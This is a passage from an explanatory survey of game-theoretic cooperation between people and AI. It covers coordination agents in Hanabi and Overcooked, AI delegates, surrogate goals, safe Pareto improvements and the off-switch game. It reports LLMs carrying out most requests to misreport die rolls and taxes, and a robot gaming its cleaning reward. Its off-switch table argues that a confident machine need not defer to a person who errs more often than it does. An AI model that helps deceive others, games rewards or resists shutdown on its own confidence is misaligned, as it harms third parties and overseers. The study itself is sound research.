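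The supplement to Quek's paper also argues that if people are less trusting when lives are at stake, a laboratory experiment probably underestimates how much conflict the lack of enforcement causes. This is a plausible guess, but the experiment could not test it. The early ultimatum game experiments with larger sums provide only limited reassurance, because they stopped at $100 and did not involve promises.

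### Threats from a machine

Few experiments expose people to threats they know come from an AI. The best recent evidence comes from GPT-5.2's conversations with Anwar and Georgalos's participants. In the one-chat treatment, nearly every participant who talked to the model read a threat before choosing, and most then cooperated. But the same messages usually contained a promise, and often an explanation of the payoffs or a proposal to cooperate, so the experiment can't show whether the threats themselves had any effect.

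GPT-5.2's threats were also mild. The model said it would stop cooperating with someone who defected, which protects a player from being exploited again. Ben's threat to retaliate is harder to believe, because carrying it out leaves him worse off. People may doubt such a threat from a machine that seems to have no anger to act on. Or they may take it more seriously than a person's, because they expect a program to follow its rule even when that leaves it worse off. Neither Anwar and Georgalos's results nor Wang and colleagues' can show which reaction is more likely.

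Crisis simulations that give people and LLMs the same scenario can show whether an LLM in the role of a national leader escalates more readily than a person would, but not whether a human opponent would believe the LLM's threats, or back down if she did.

A version of Ann and Ben's game could test this directly. Participants would play Ann, and Ben would be either a person or an AI that threatens to retaliate if she refuses to help. Some participants would know that the threat was binding, while others would be told so only by Ben. Ann gets 2 points if she helps. If she refuses, she gets 4 if Ben is bluffing and 1 if he isn't. If she cares only about points, she should give in when she thinks he is more than two-thirds likely to retaliate. Asking participants to estimate that chance would show whether they believed the AI, and would separate those who gave in out of fear from those who wanted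 to help anyway.

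## Coordination when both sides want the same thing

Players who want exactly the same outcome don't have to worry, as Ann did about Ben, that their partner will keep the gains. But they can still fail to cooperate if there are several good ways to work together and they choose different ones.

### Two equally good equilibria

Suppose two cooks share a kitchen with a ring-shaped corridor. Each earns a point if they walk the same way round; otherwise they collide and earn nothing.

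| | Second cook goes clockwise | Second cook goes anticlockwise |
|---|---|---|
| First cook goes clockwise | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First cook goes anticlockwise | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Both matching outcomes are Nash equilibria. The cooks' payoffs are always equal, so the envy and guilt terms in the Fehr-Schmidt model never apply, and neither cook can gain by exploiting the other. Each cook's best choice depends only on what she expects her partner to do. She should go clockwise if she thinks her partner is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. Two cooks with no basis for predicting each other will collide half the time.

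People often solve such problems with a convention, such as driving on the left, which each person follows because she expects everyone else to. Talking also works. A cook who says "clockwise" has no reason to lie, so even cheap talk is credible here. But in the experiments below, players could not talk freely and had to work out each other's plans mainly from their actions.

### How a machine learns a private convention

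In self-play, an agent trains with copies of itself. It plays both cooks and adjusts its choices by trial and error to raise their joint score. If it goes clockwise with probability *p*, the copies match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5, 0.52 when *p* is 0.6 and 0.82 when *p* is 0.9. A small accidental lean towards clockwise therefore scores slightly better, and training strengthens it until the agent always goes clockwise. A second training run may produce an agent that always goes anticlockwise. Each agent scores perfectly with a copy of itself, but the two collide whenever they play together. A person who plays with one of them cannot know which convention it learned.

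Self-play has produced superhuman players of chess and Go. In these games one side's gain is the other's loss, so an opponent's unexpected mistake only helps the agent. When both sides share the reward, an agent that relies on its partner to make the best move may end up with the worst outcome if she doesn't. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) explain this difference in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*.

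More complicated games allow stranger conventions. In the card game Hanabi, players build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. They see their partner's cards but not their own, and can communicate only through a limited number of hints about colour or number. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that used a hint about a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", while a separately trained agent took the same hint to mean "play your second card". Agents of this type averaged 23.97 points when paired with themselves but only 2.52 when paired with separately trained agents. *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (Cui, Hu and colleagues, 2022) calls such arbitrary conventions "handshakes".

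### Other-play

Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, prevents an agent from relying on arbitrary labels:

1. The designer lists the game's symmetries, which are ways of relabelling it that change nothing important. In Hanabi, for example, swapping red and blue throughout leaves the game the same.
2. In each training game, the two copies see the game under different, randomly chosen labels.
3. The agent learns whatever earns the most on average across these relabellings.

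A convention such as "red means play" now fails in training, because one copy's red may be the other's blue.

Hu and colleagues illustrate other-play with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Matching on any of nine levers scores 1 point, and matching on the tenth scores 0.9. Agents trained by self-play settle on one of the nine, but separately trained agents usually settle on different ones. Two players who choose at random among the nine match one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Agents trained by other-play choose the tenth lever, because it is the only one a stranger can pick out without labels, and they score 0.9.

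Other-play needs an option that stands out in this way. In the corridor game, shuffling the labels gives every strategy an average of 0.5, so other-play cannot do better than chance in a single meeting. A third option would help, such as both cooks waiting for 0.7 points each. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses games with this structure, in which two conventions are equally good and a safe fallback scores less. LLMs might coordinate with people more easily than self-play agents do, because they learn from text full of human conventions. But games between LLMs cannot show this, as an early test of other-play with people illustrates.

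Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club each play one game of Hanabi with a self-play bot and one with an other-play bot. The table gives average scores. The other-play bot's first two figures are averages for agents of its type.

| Bot | With itself | With separately trained agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.0 | 21.0 | 9.2 |
| Other-play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 15.8 |

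The other-play bot did better than the self-play bot in 15 of 20 comparisons with the same deck, tied in two and lost in three. This version of the self-play bot could cooperate with separately trained agents, so the two bots had looked almost equally good before they played with people.

Other-play also requires the designer to know the symmetries, which are hard to find in complicated games. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a way to learn them. Cui and colleagues avoid the problem with level-k reasoning, in which each agent learns to play with the agent one level below. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time.

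### Learning from people or from varied partners

Another approach is to give the agent better training partners. Most of these experiments use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it. The players share a reward for each delivery.

Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each of five kitchens, trained a network to predict a player's next move, and trained an agent with this human model as its partner. In the user study, 60 people each played in all five kitchens with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than one trained by self-play and one trained in a population of agents that learned together. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

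In the ring-shaped kitchen, the agents that had never trained with a human model usually kept going in one direction and colliding with people until the people gave way. People learned to work around this, which may be why training with a human model helped less with real people than in simulations. A good team score therefore may not show how much of the adapting the person does.

Two years later, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, replaced the human model with a varied population. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, has two stages:

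1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play, so that they settle on different conventions. Save each one before training, about halfway through and at the end.
2. Freeze these 96 partners and train a new agent to play as well as possible with all of them.

Some partners go clockwise and others anticlockwise, so the new agent has to watch what its partner does. Because the partners are frozen, the agent has to do all the adapting. This explains why training with frozen partners worked better than training a population of agents together, since agents that learn together tend to converge on the same way of playing.

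Strouse and colleagues had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. People delivered more soup with agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play than with those trained by self-play, population training or training with a human model, and they preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agents to all three. The comparison with the human model was not entirely fair, because that model was trained on half of just five recorded games in each kitchen, so it doesn't show that training with varied machine partners is better than training with a good model of people.

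A varied population of training partners can also lack preferences that real people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes only tomato soup. A Fictitious Co-Play agent, whose training partners all tried to maximise the score, added onions to her pot and made the soup worthless. Her goal differed slightly from the agent's, and the agent would have had to learn it.

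### Unfamiliar kitchens

These agents had trained in the same kitchens where they met people. Carroll and colleagues suggested that training in many kitchens might force an agent to learn more general habits, which would make self-play work. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found only partial support for this in a simple foraging task. Self-play across many environments produced agents that coped with new surroundings but still formed conventions. With new partners in new surroundings, they earned only about half as much as agents that had also trained with varied partners.

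Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people play Overcooked with six agents. The agent that had trained with varied partners in varied kitchens earned the highest average score, although it had never seen the two test kitchens and four of the other five agents had trained in them. Participants also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating. Variety alone may not explain its success, because the agent was also trained to predict what would happen next in the game, and without that training it did worse when paired with separately trained agents.

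### Is a more capable partner a better one?

An agent needs some competence, but its skill with other machines is a poor measure of how well it works with people. Hu and colleagues' self-play bot came within about a point of a perfect score when playing with itself, but averaged 9.2 with people. Practising with weak partners can also make an agent better at cooperating. When Strouse and colleagues removed the untrained and half-trained partners from the agent's training population, average soup deliveries with a simulated human partner fell from 10.6 to 4.7, and real people also delivered significantly less soup with this version.

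People may not like an agent even when they score well with it. In a 2021 experiment, 29 people each played three games of Hanabi with an other-play bot and three with SmartBot, which follows handwritten rules based on common human conventions. Scores with the two bots did not differ significantly, but participants preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and found it easier to understand. The three participants who reached 24 points in a game with the other-play bot still gave SmartBot the strongest possible preference. One participant complained that the other-play bot threw away the information she gave it.

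*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this up with 241 people and eight bots, one of which chose its moves at random. Each participant played four games with each of two bots and rated them as teammates. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the ratings, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one.

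| Measure | All eight bots | Without the random bot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the person | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Score with itself | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Score with a range of other bots | 0.37 | 0.05 |
| How often it discarded a card it knew was playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |

People can tell a hopeless partner from a competent one, but among competent bots, a bot's score when playing with a person accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in ratings (a correlation of 0.20). Its score when playing with other bots was not significantly related to ratings.

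But visible blunders seem to matter. Participants could press a button when a move looked questionable. Of the presses that followed a played card, 43 per cent were for a card the bot should have known it couldn't play. Siu and colleagues estimate that discarding a known playable card one percentage point more often would lower a bot's rating by 9 points out of 35. That is an extrapolation, because none of the competent bots did this more than about 0.5 per cent of the time in games with other bots. The study had only eight bots, so other differences between them could also explain the correlations.

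Some of the best-rated bots used off-belief learning, which starts from a strategy that takes hints at face value. These bots also scored highly with copies of themselves, so a bot can be both skilled and well liked. SmartBot and the other-play bot received similar ratings this time, unlike in 2021, possibly because about two thirds of the earlier participants were experienced Hanabi players, who rated the other-play bot much lower than novices did.

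### What a designer should measure

The main measure of an agent should be its score with people who have not met it before, since both sides want a high score. Scores with other machines are useful for ruling out bad agents but not for choosing among good ones. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) reports an Overcooked experiment with 40 people in which human-AI teams generally scored lower than teams of AIs. The study also counted collisions per delivery, which can reveal poor coordination that the score does not reflect.

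A single early score is not enough to compare an AI partner with a human one. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), human pairs improved from game to game in Overcooked, while human-AI pairs stayed at about the same level. An AI could therefore be a better partner than a human in the first game and a worse one later. People also tended to take over deliveries from the AI, but the score did not change, so a designer who cares about the division of work has to measure it separately.

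A team can score poorly partly because the person finds the agent hard to predict. In the corridor game, a person who predicts her partner's direction correctly 90 per cent of the time earns 0.9 points on average, compared with 0.5 if she guesses. A designer could pause the game, ask her what the agent will do next and check her answer, which is more reliable than asking whether the agent seems predictable. But predictability should not be the goal, because a Hanabi partner who discards a card on every turn is perfectly predictable but useless.

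People's willingness to keep using a system matters most when they are free to stop, but questionnaires measure it only indirectly. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops scales for how cooperative a partner seems, based partly on data from 94 people who each played Hanabi with a person and two bots. In this study and those by Strouse, Siu and Zhang and their colleagues, participants played a set number of games and could not switch to a partner they liked better.

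Letting people choose whether to work with an agent could change which agent is best. Suppose a person scores 10 points working alone, 20 with agent A and 17 with agent B. A designer who measured only the team score would choose A. But if half of users keep working with A, 90 per cent keep working with B, and the rest work alone, the average is 15 points for people offered A and 16.3 for people offered B.

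## Acting through an AI delegate

A person can have an AI system play a game with others on her behalf, instead of playing alongside it herself. She is then the principal, and the system is her delegate. Some companies already do this. Wang and colleagues give the example of Walmart, which uses AI agents from Pactum to negotiate with human vendors, closing deals in days rather than weeks or months.

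Delegation can change the outcome in three ways. The principal may ask for something she wouldn't do herself, the delegate may act differently from a person given the same instructions, and the people who face the delegate may treat it differently than they would treat the principal.

### A delegate that refuses low offers

In theory, a delegate can be valuable simply because its rule is fixed. In an ultimatum game over $10 with whole-dollar offers, where both players care only about money, a responder who plays for herself accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. She could instead send a delegate that refuses anything below $5.

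| What the proposer knows | Proposer's best offer | Responder gets |
|---|---|---|
| There is no delegate | $1 | $1 |
| The delegate refuses less than $5, and nobody can change this | $5 | $5 |
| The delegate refuses less than $5, but the responder can overrule it | $1 | $1, after overruling it |
| Nothing about the delegate's instruction | $1 | $0 |

The responder gains $4 if the proposer can see the instruction and knows it is irrevocable. If he can't see it, he offers $1 as before, the delegate refuses, and she gets nothing instead of $1. Real proposers usually offer $4 or $5, so a visible instruction would gain her less and a hidden one could cost her more.

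If a responder can secure $5 of a $10 pot by having her delegate visibly refuse anything less, she might try to secure $9. A proposer who cared only about money would agree, but one who dislikes getting less than she does might not. If the strength of that dislike, α in the Fehr-Schmidt model, is 0.5, keeping $*x* is worth *x* − 0.5(10 − 2*x*), or 2*x* − 5, to him. He would rather have no deal than keep less than $2.50, so a delegate that demands $8 gets nothing.

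The proposer may also have a delegate, perhaps one that never offers more than $3. If both principals commit before seeing the other's instruction, their delegates cannot agree and neither gets anything. In *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) describes the same danger for AI systems that each lock in a demand for 60 per cent.

### Deciding in advance

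Giving instructions may also change what a principal wants. De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019), in *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, found that people programmed autonomous vehicles to be more cooperative than they themselves were when driving. The study had 1,225 volunteers take part in a computerised social dilemma, according to USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019). The researchers had expected AI representatives to make people more selfish, as human intermediaries had in some earlier work. They attribute the result to selfish short-term rewards being less salient when people program a vehicle than when they drive one.

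Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022), in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, tested delegation in groups of six. Each player started with 40 units and contributed 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's contributions reached 120, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all had a 90 per cent chance of losing it. A player who contributed 2 in every round kept 20 units if the group succeeded, while one who contributed nothing could expect to keep 4 if it failed.

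Some participants played for themselves. Others either chose one of five ready-made delegates or set the rules for how a delegate would respond to the rest of the group, and could not intervene afterwards.

| Who played | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|
| People | 8 of 12 |
| Ready-made delegates | 13 of 15 |
| Delegates that participants had customised | 7 of 8 |
| Three people and three customised delegates | 11 of 16 |

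Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegates work as commitment devices. A person may set out to contribute and then stop because she is tempted to let others pay or feels betrayed by someone who contributes less, but a delegate carries out the original plan. However, there were few groups, and even with both kinds of delegate combined, a gap this large between the delegate and human groups could easily arise by chance.

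People may act more fairly through a machine mostly because they have to plan ahead. Fernández Domingos and colleagues describe another study by de Melo in which people behaved more fairly through a machine than in person, but were just as fair as with the machine when they stated in advance what they would do in every possible situation. Planning doesn't always make people kinder, though. The same paper cites several studies in which people who designed agents for negotiation or trading made the agents more selfish, closer to the self-interested player of textbook game theory.

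A larger follow-up, *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. In it, 460 people played in groups of four, with a target of 80 and a 50 per cent risk of loss if they missed it. When players could contribute 0, 2 or 4 per round, groups with delegates contributed more but were not significantly more successful. When players could also contribute 1 or 3, 91 per cent of groups without delegates reached the target, compared with about half of those with delegates.

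Committing in advance was a disadvantage here. People who played for themselves could adjust their contributions as the total approached 80, but the delegates followed rules that their principals had written before seeing the others play, so some groups overshot and others fell just short. The lower risk also changed the incentives. A player who contributed her fair share to a successful group kept 20 units, and members of a group that contributed nothing had an expected payoff of 20 too.

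Delegation seemed to help people recover from failure. The researchers asked the same groups, without warning, to play a second game, and let principals revise their instructions. Principals whose groups had failed raised their contributions much more than those whose groups had succeeded. Among groups without delegates, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, although only seven had failed.

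### Cheating through a machine

A principal can also use a delegate to do something she would be ashamed to do openly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a task in which participants reported ten die rolls and earned one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who always reported a six earned 60.

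In the first experiment, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple program to report them. In the second, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and about half did. The results were very similar.

| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each number | about 75% |
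| Chose example data for the program to learn from | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Köbis and colleagues think that vague instructions make it easier to cheat with a clear conscience. To cheat with explicit rules, a participant has to write that a roll of two should be reported as a six. If she uses a dial instead, she only has to ask for more profit, and the program works out which rolls to misreport.

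The last figure may exaggerate this effect. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so participants who set it at random would have been classed as honest about 14 per cent of the time. The main findings also held when the researchers compared the reported rolls instead of these categories, but random settings would have inflated the reported rolls too. The explicit rules don't have this problem, since nobody is likely to write a consistent set of false reports by accident.

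The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. The participants said that about a quarter of their instructions asked for some cheating, and this share did not differ significantly between human and machine agents. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet carried out 98 per cent of the requests to cheat as much as possible, and Llama 3.3 carried out 79 per cent. Many of the human agents reported honestly instead, even though they lost money by disobeying.

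A similar pattern appeared when participants reported earnings subject to a 35 per cent tax that went to the Red Cross. Principals intended machines to declare 83 per cent of income and human agents 85 per cent. Across both tasks, human agents complied with roughly 25 to 40 per cent of requests for full cheating, and the LLMs with roughly 60 to 95 per cent.

A developer can reduce this obedience, but a general reminder about honesty wasn't enough for most of the models. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the principal's instructions worked best. This is difficult to apply widely because someone has to anticipate each kind of cheating and write a ban for it.

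### Why the interface matters

Principals in the experiments on cooperation and cheating gave their instructions in advance, but only some could see what they were asking for. In the group dilemma, a principal customised her delegate by specifying what it should contribute in different situations, before anyone had provoked her. Principals who used the dial in the cheating experiments did not see the individual lies.

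This suggests that designers should let people plan ahead but make them state what the delegate may do. A negotiating agent could ask its principal whether it may conceal a defect from a buyer, rather than how much she values profit. This would not prevent all cheating, since about a quarter of participants cheated even when they had to write the rules.

The tasks also had different incentives. Someone who chose a selfish delegate in the group dilemma risked losing her own money, while someone who inflated her die rolls was certain to earn more. This may explain why people chose differently even when they selected ready-made agents in both tasks. Participants in the group dilemma favoured generous and reciprocating delegates. In a supplementary experiment by Köbis and colleagues, principals who could see agents' past die-roll reports preferred dishonest agents, and were more likely to choose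 a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. Researchers would have to vary timing, wording and incentives within one task to separate their effects.

### Facing somebody else's delegate

An AI delegate's earnings go to the person it acts for, so anyone who exploits the delegate takes money from that person. Von Schenk and colleagues found that this makes people more generous towards a machine, though still slightly less generous than they are towards a human.

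Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found such a gap in five games. In their main experiment, 2,905 people played with partners who could have a January 2023 version of ChatGPT decide for them. In some groups the computer assigned decisions to ChatGPT at random, and in others the partner chose whether to delegate. The partner received the payoff either way. Participants who knew when ChatGPT was deciding gave separate answers for ChatGPT's decisions and human decisions.

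| Participant's decision | Person decides for the partner | ChatGPT decides for the partner |
|---|---|---|
| Trust game: sent money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: average return, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperated | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperated | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: chose the most popular option | 69% | 60% |
| Ultimatum game: average offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
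| Ultimatum game: lowest offer accepted | 4.12 | 4.17 |

All these differences are statistically significant and tend to lower payoffs. They probably have more than one cause. In the coordination game, players earned more if they picked the same planet from a list of five, so selfishness gave them no reason to avoid the most popular one. They may have been less sure what ChatGPT would pick. The lower returns in the trust game are harder to explain this way, because participants decided what to return assuming their partner had already trusted them. In a questionnaire, participants said they trusted the AI less than people and cared less about equality when the AI made the decisions.

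Participants didn't seem to punish partners for choosing to delegate. They were about as generous when the partner had chosen ChatGPT as when the computer had assigned it. It also made no difference whether ChatGPT's choices reflected the partner's answers to seven questions about her personality.

In another condition, participants knew that their partner might have delegated, but not whether the partner had. They behaved much as they did towards people, although they expected others to delegate often. Principals delegated in 41 per cent of decisions when they could hide it and 38 per cent when they could not. As in Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' experiment with S++, disclosure reduced cooperation.

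The design may exaggerate the negative effect of disclosure. Participants who knew when ChatGPT was deciding had to give two answers side by side, one for when it was deciding and one for when it wasn't, which may have encouraged them to treat the two cases differently. Those who were unsure gave only one answer. Dvorak and colleagues also gave no feedback between games, so participants couldn't correct mistaken beliefs about what ChatGPT would do.

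### Who gains

ChatGPT always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, which helped the other player more than its principal. Each player got 5 points if both cooperated and 3 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 8 and the cooperator got 1. The average cooperation rates in the table imply the following payoffs.

| | Principal's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both people decide for themselves | 4.4 | 4.4 |
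| ChatGPT decides, and the other player treats it like a person | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| ChatGPT decides, and the other player cooperates less | 3.0 | 6.5 |

The two players together earn more with the delegate, but the principal loses about 1.4 points. Most of this loss comes from ChatGPT's unconditional cooperation, and about 0.3 points come from the other player's reaction to it. A principal might therefore do better to change her delegate's instructions than to hide the delegate.

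In the ultimatum game, ChatGPT also made higher offers than people did and accepted lower ones. Average payoffs rose because fewer offers were rejected. But proposers have a reason to offer less if they know that the responder's delegate will accept little. A delegate that refuses less than $5 has the opposite effect. In the trust game, ChatGPT often sent money but returned little, which favoured the trustee.

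A delegate can reach agreement quickly without serving its principal well. Walmart may benefit from closing deals in days, but either side could have got the better terms. A newer model could also negotiate a different division of the gains, since models vary widely in how often they cooperate.

### Threats against a delegate

An AI delegate can also become a target in a conflict. Clifton was particularly concerned about threats that AI systems, or people assisted by them, might make against one another. Some would target what a delegate needs, such as its computing resources or its ability to keep its principal safe. Others would target the principal's terminal values, the things she cares about for their own sake. Clifton thought the second kind might be much worse.

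Suppose a threatener demands 30 points from the principal. If he threatens to destroy equipment worth 20 points to her, she should refuse even if she is certain he will do it. If he threatens to harm something worth 100 points to her, such as the welfare of people she loves, she has a reason to give in when she thinks the chance he will do it is above 30 per cent. A threatener who wants a large concession therefore has a reason to target what she values most, which also makes the damage greater if she refuses and he carries out the threat.

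Clifton asked what would lead a threatener to prefer one kind of target to the other, in the hope of steering conflicts towards lower stakes. He also asked how limiting interactions between people and AI delegates could reduce the risk of threats.

### Surrogate goals

One proposal is to give the delegate a surrogate goal, a harmless goal for threateners to target. According to CLR's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in a 2017 blog post. In one version, the designer makes the delegate care slightly more about the surrogate goal than about the original one.

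For example, the delegate might treat the deletion of a meaningless computer file as a loss of 101 points. The threatener then has more leverage threatening the file than threatening something worth 100 points to the principal. If the delegate refuses to pay and the threatener deletes the file, the principal loses nothing she cares about.

Suppose the delegate pays the 30 points in 80 per cent of cases, and the threatener carries out his threat otherwise. The principal then loses an average of 44 points per threat without the surrogate goal (0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 100) and 24 with it. The surrogate goal makes failed threats less harmful but doesn't stop extortion, because she still pays when the delegate gives in.

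For this to work, several things must be true:

- The threatener must know about the surrogate goal and believe that the delegate acts on it.
- Threatening the file must be no harder or more expensive than threatening the original target.
- The delegate must give in about as often as before. If it gives in more often, it rewards threats. If it gives in less often, the threatener may return to the original target.
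- The principal must not overrule the delegate. She knows the file is worthless and will be tempted to refuse every demand, in which case the threatener has no reason to target it.

Harmless threats may also become more common, for instance because the police ignore them or the threatener feels no guilt. If the surrogate goal doubled the number of threats, the principal would lose 48 points for every 44 she lost before.

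### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are closely related to the more general idea of a safe Pareto improvement. A Pareto improvement makes nobody worse off and, in the usual sense, at least one person better off. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) asked whether principals can improve on telling their delegates to do their best, without having to predict how the delegates will play.

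In one example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each lets a commission decide whether to claim it. A commission can claim the desert with an army or keep its army at home and yield. If both claim it, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead instruct their commissions to use no armies, but to treat two competing unarmed claims as if they were as bad as the war.

| What the commissions would have done | Countries' payoffs | What they do under the new instructions | Countries' payoffs |
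|---|---|---|---|
| Both claim the desert with armies | −3, −3 | Both claim it without armies | 1, 1 |
| Only the first claims it | 2, 0 | Only the first claims it | 2, 0 |
| Only the second claims it | 0, 2 | Only the second claims it | 0, 2 |
| Neither claims it | 1, 1 | Neither claims it | 1, 1 |

The commissions are instructed to value the unarmed clash at −3 for each country, so they face the same numbers as before and should make the same choices. But the clash is really worth 1 to each country, so both gain 4 points whenever there would have been a war and lose nothing otherwise.

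Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game under the new instructions, Π the outcome that the delegates reach and *u* the principals' payoffs. Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement if

*u*(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*(Π(Γ))

for every principal with certainty. If each commission would have claimed the desert with an army a quarter of the time, which is an equilibrium, the chance of war is 1 in 16 and each country gains 0.25 points on average. The countries don't need to know this chance to see that the new instructions are safe.

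The instructions must be public and binding, and the delegates must not be able to make further commitments of their own. Each instruction must also apply only if the other country gives a matching one, because disarming alone would be dangerous. A country that sends an army against an unarmed rival gets 5 points and leaves the rival with −5. More recent work explores other arrangements. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) considers commitments that others can verify after the fact, and *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) uses programs that renegotiate when their first choices would leave both sides worse off than necessary.

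Sometimes only one principal needs to change her delegate's goals and options. One objection is that a principal who alone can commit might as well make an aggressive demand, like the responder whose delegate holds out for $9. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the other side may resist coercion out of a sense of fairness or to protect its reputation. Rejected offers in ultimatum games support the point about fairness. The other side has less reason to resist a change that leaves it no worse off.

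Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that delegates play two games in the same way if the payoffs have the same structure after removing options that are always worse than another. This is the assumption most open to doubt when people are involved, because labels and context can matter, as Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge. Context mattered to the participants in Blonski and colleagues' study, who cooperated less with an algorithm that imitated people than with actual people, although the payoffs were identical.

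A human commission might likewise fear a war but not an unarmed clash, whatever value its instructions assign to each. Suppose the first country would have yielded to the second country's army, leaving the first with a payoff of 0 and the second with 2. If the first country's commission is bold enough to make an unarmed claim instead, both countries get 1. The second country is then worse off than without the new instructions, so the improvement is no longer safe.

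## Assistance games: a machine that is unsure what a person wants

The delegates in the desert game received their goals as explicit instructions. People often can't state what they want precisely enough for this to work. If a designer rewards a vacuum robot for cleaning up dirt, the robot can earn the most reward by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to argue for a machine whose only aim is to give a person what she wants. The machine starts out unsure what that is and has to learn it from what she does.

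### Learning a goal by watching

In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on the person's goal, which only she knows. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities as it watches her. Because they share the payoff, both gain when she teaches and the machine learns, even though the game doesn't reward teaching or learning directly.

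In one of the paper's examples, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple. The machine watches, then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.52 points to her and a staple 0.48. If she acts as though she were alone, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04 points. A machine that initially considers all preferences equally likely concludes that she probably much prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, worth 46.8. If she makes one of each instead, the machine infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. This choice lowers the value of her own items by 0.04 points and raises the value of the machine's by 3.2.

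So the best way to behave in front of a learning machine can differ from the best way to behave alone. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found the same kind of teaching in the solutions to larger games.

Such solutions are hard to compute. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly. In the long run, its algorithms guarantee about 63 per cent of the payoff from the best joint plan. The paper also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more.

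### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether a machine that is unsure what a person wants would let that person switch it off. The machine can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

Suppose the machine thinks the action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 points to her and a 40 per cent chance of being worth minus 10.

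| What happens | Payoff if the action is good | Payoff if the action is bad | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine acts at once | 10 | −10 | 2 |
| It switches itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It defers to a faultless person | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| It defers to a person who errs with probability *e* | 10(1 − *e*) | −10*e* | 6 − 10*e* |

Deferring beats acting when 6 − 10*e* is more than 2, which means *e* is below 0.4. More generally, if the machine is at least 50 per cent sure that the action is good, and blocking a good action is as bad as allowing a bad one, it should defer only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. A machine that is 95 per cent sure should therefore defer only to somebody who is wrong less than 5 per cent of the time.

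Deferring to a person who makes no mistakes is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the machine believes, and it is strictly better if the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The machine needs no separate rule for accepting shutdown, because the person's pressing the switch is evidence that the action is bad.

This argument for deference has four premises:

- The machine's payoff is the same as the person's.
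- The machine is really unsure what she wants.
- She is reliable enough to be worth asking.
- The machine has a correct model of how her choices relate to her goals.

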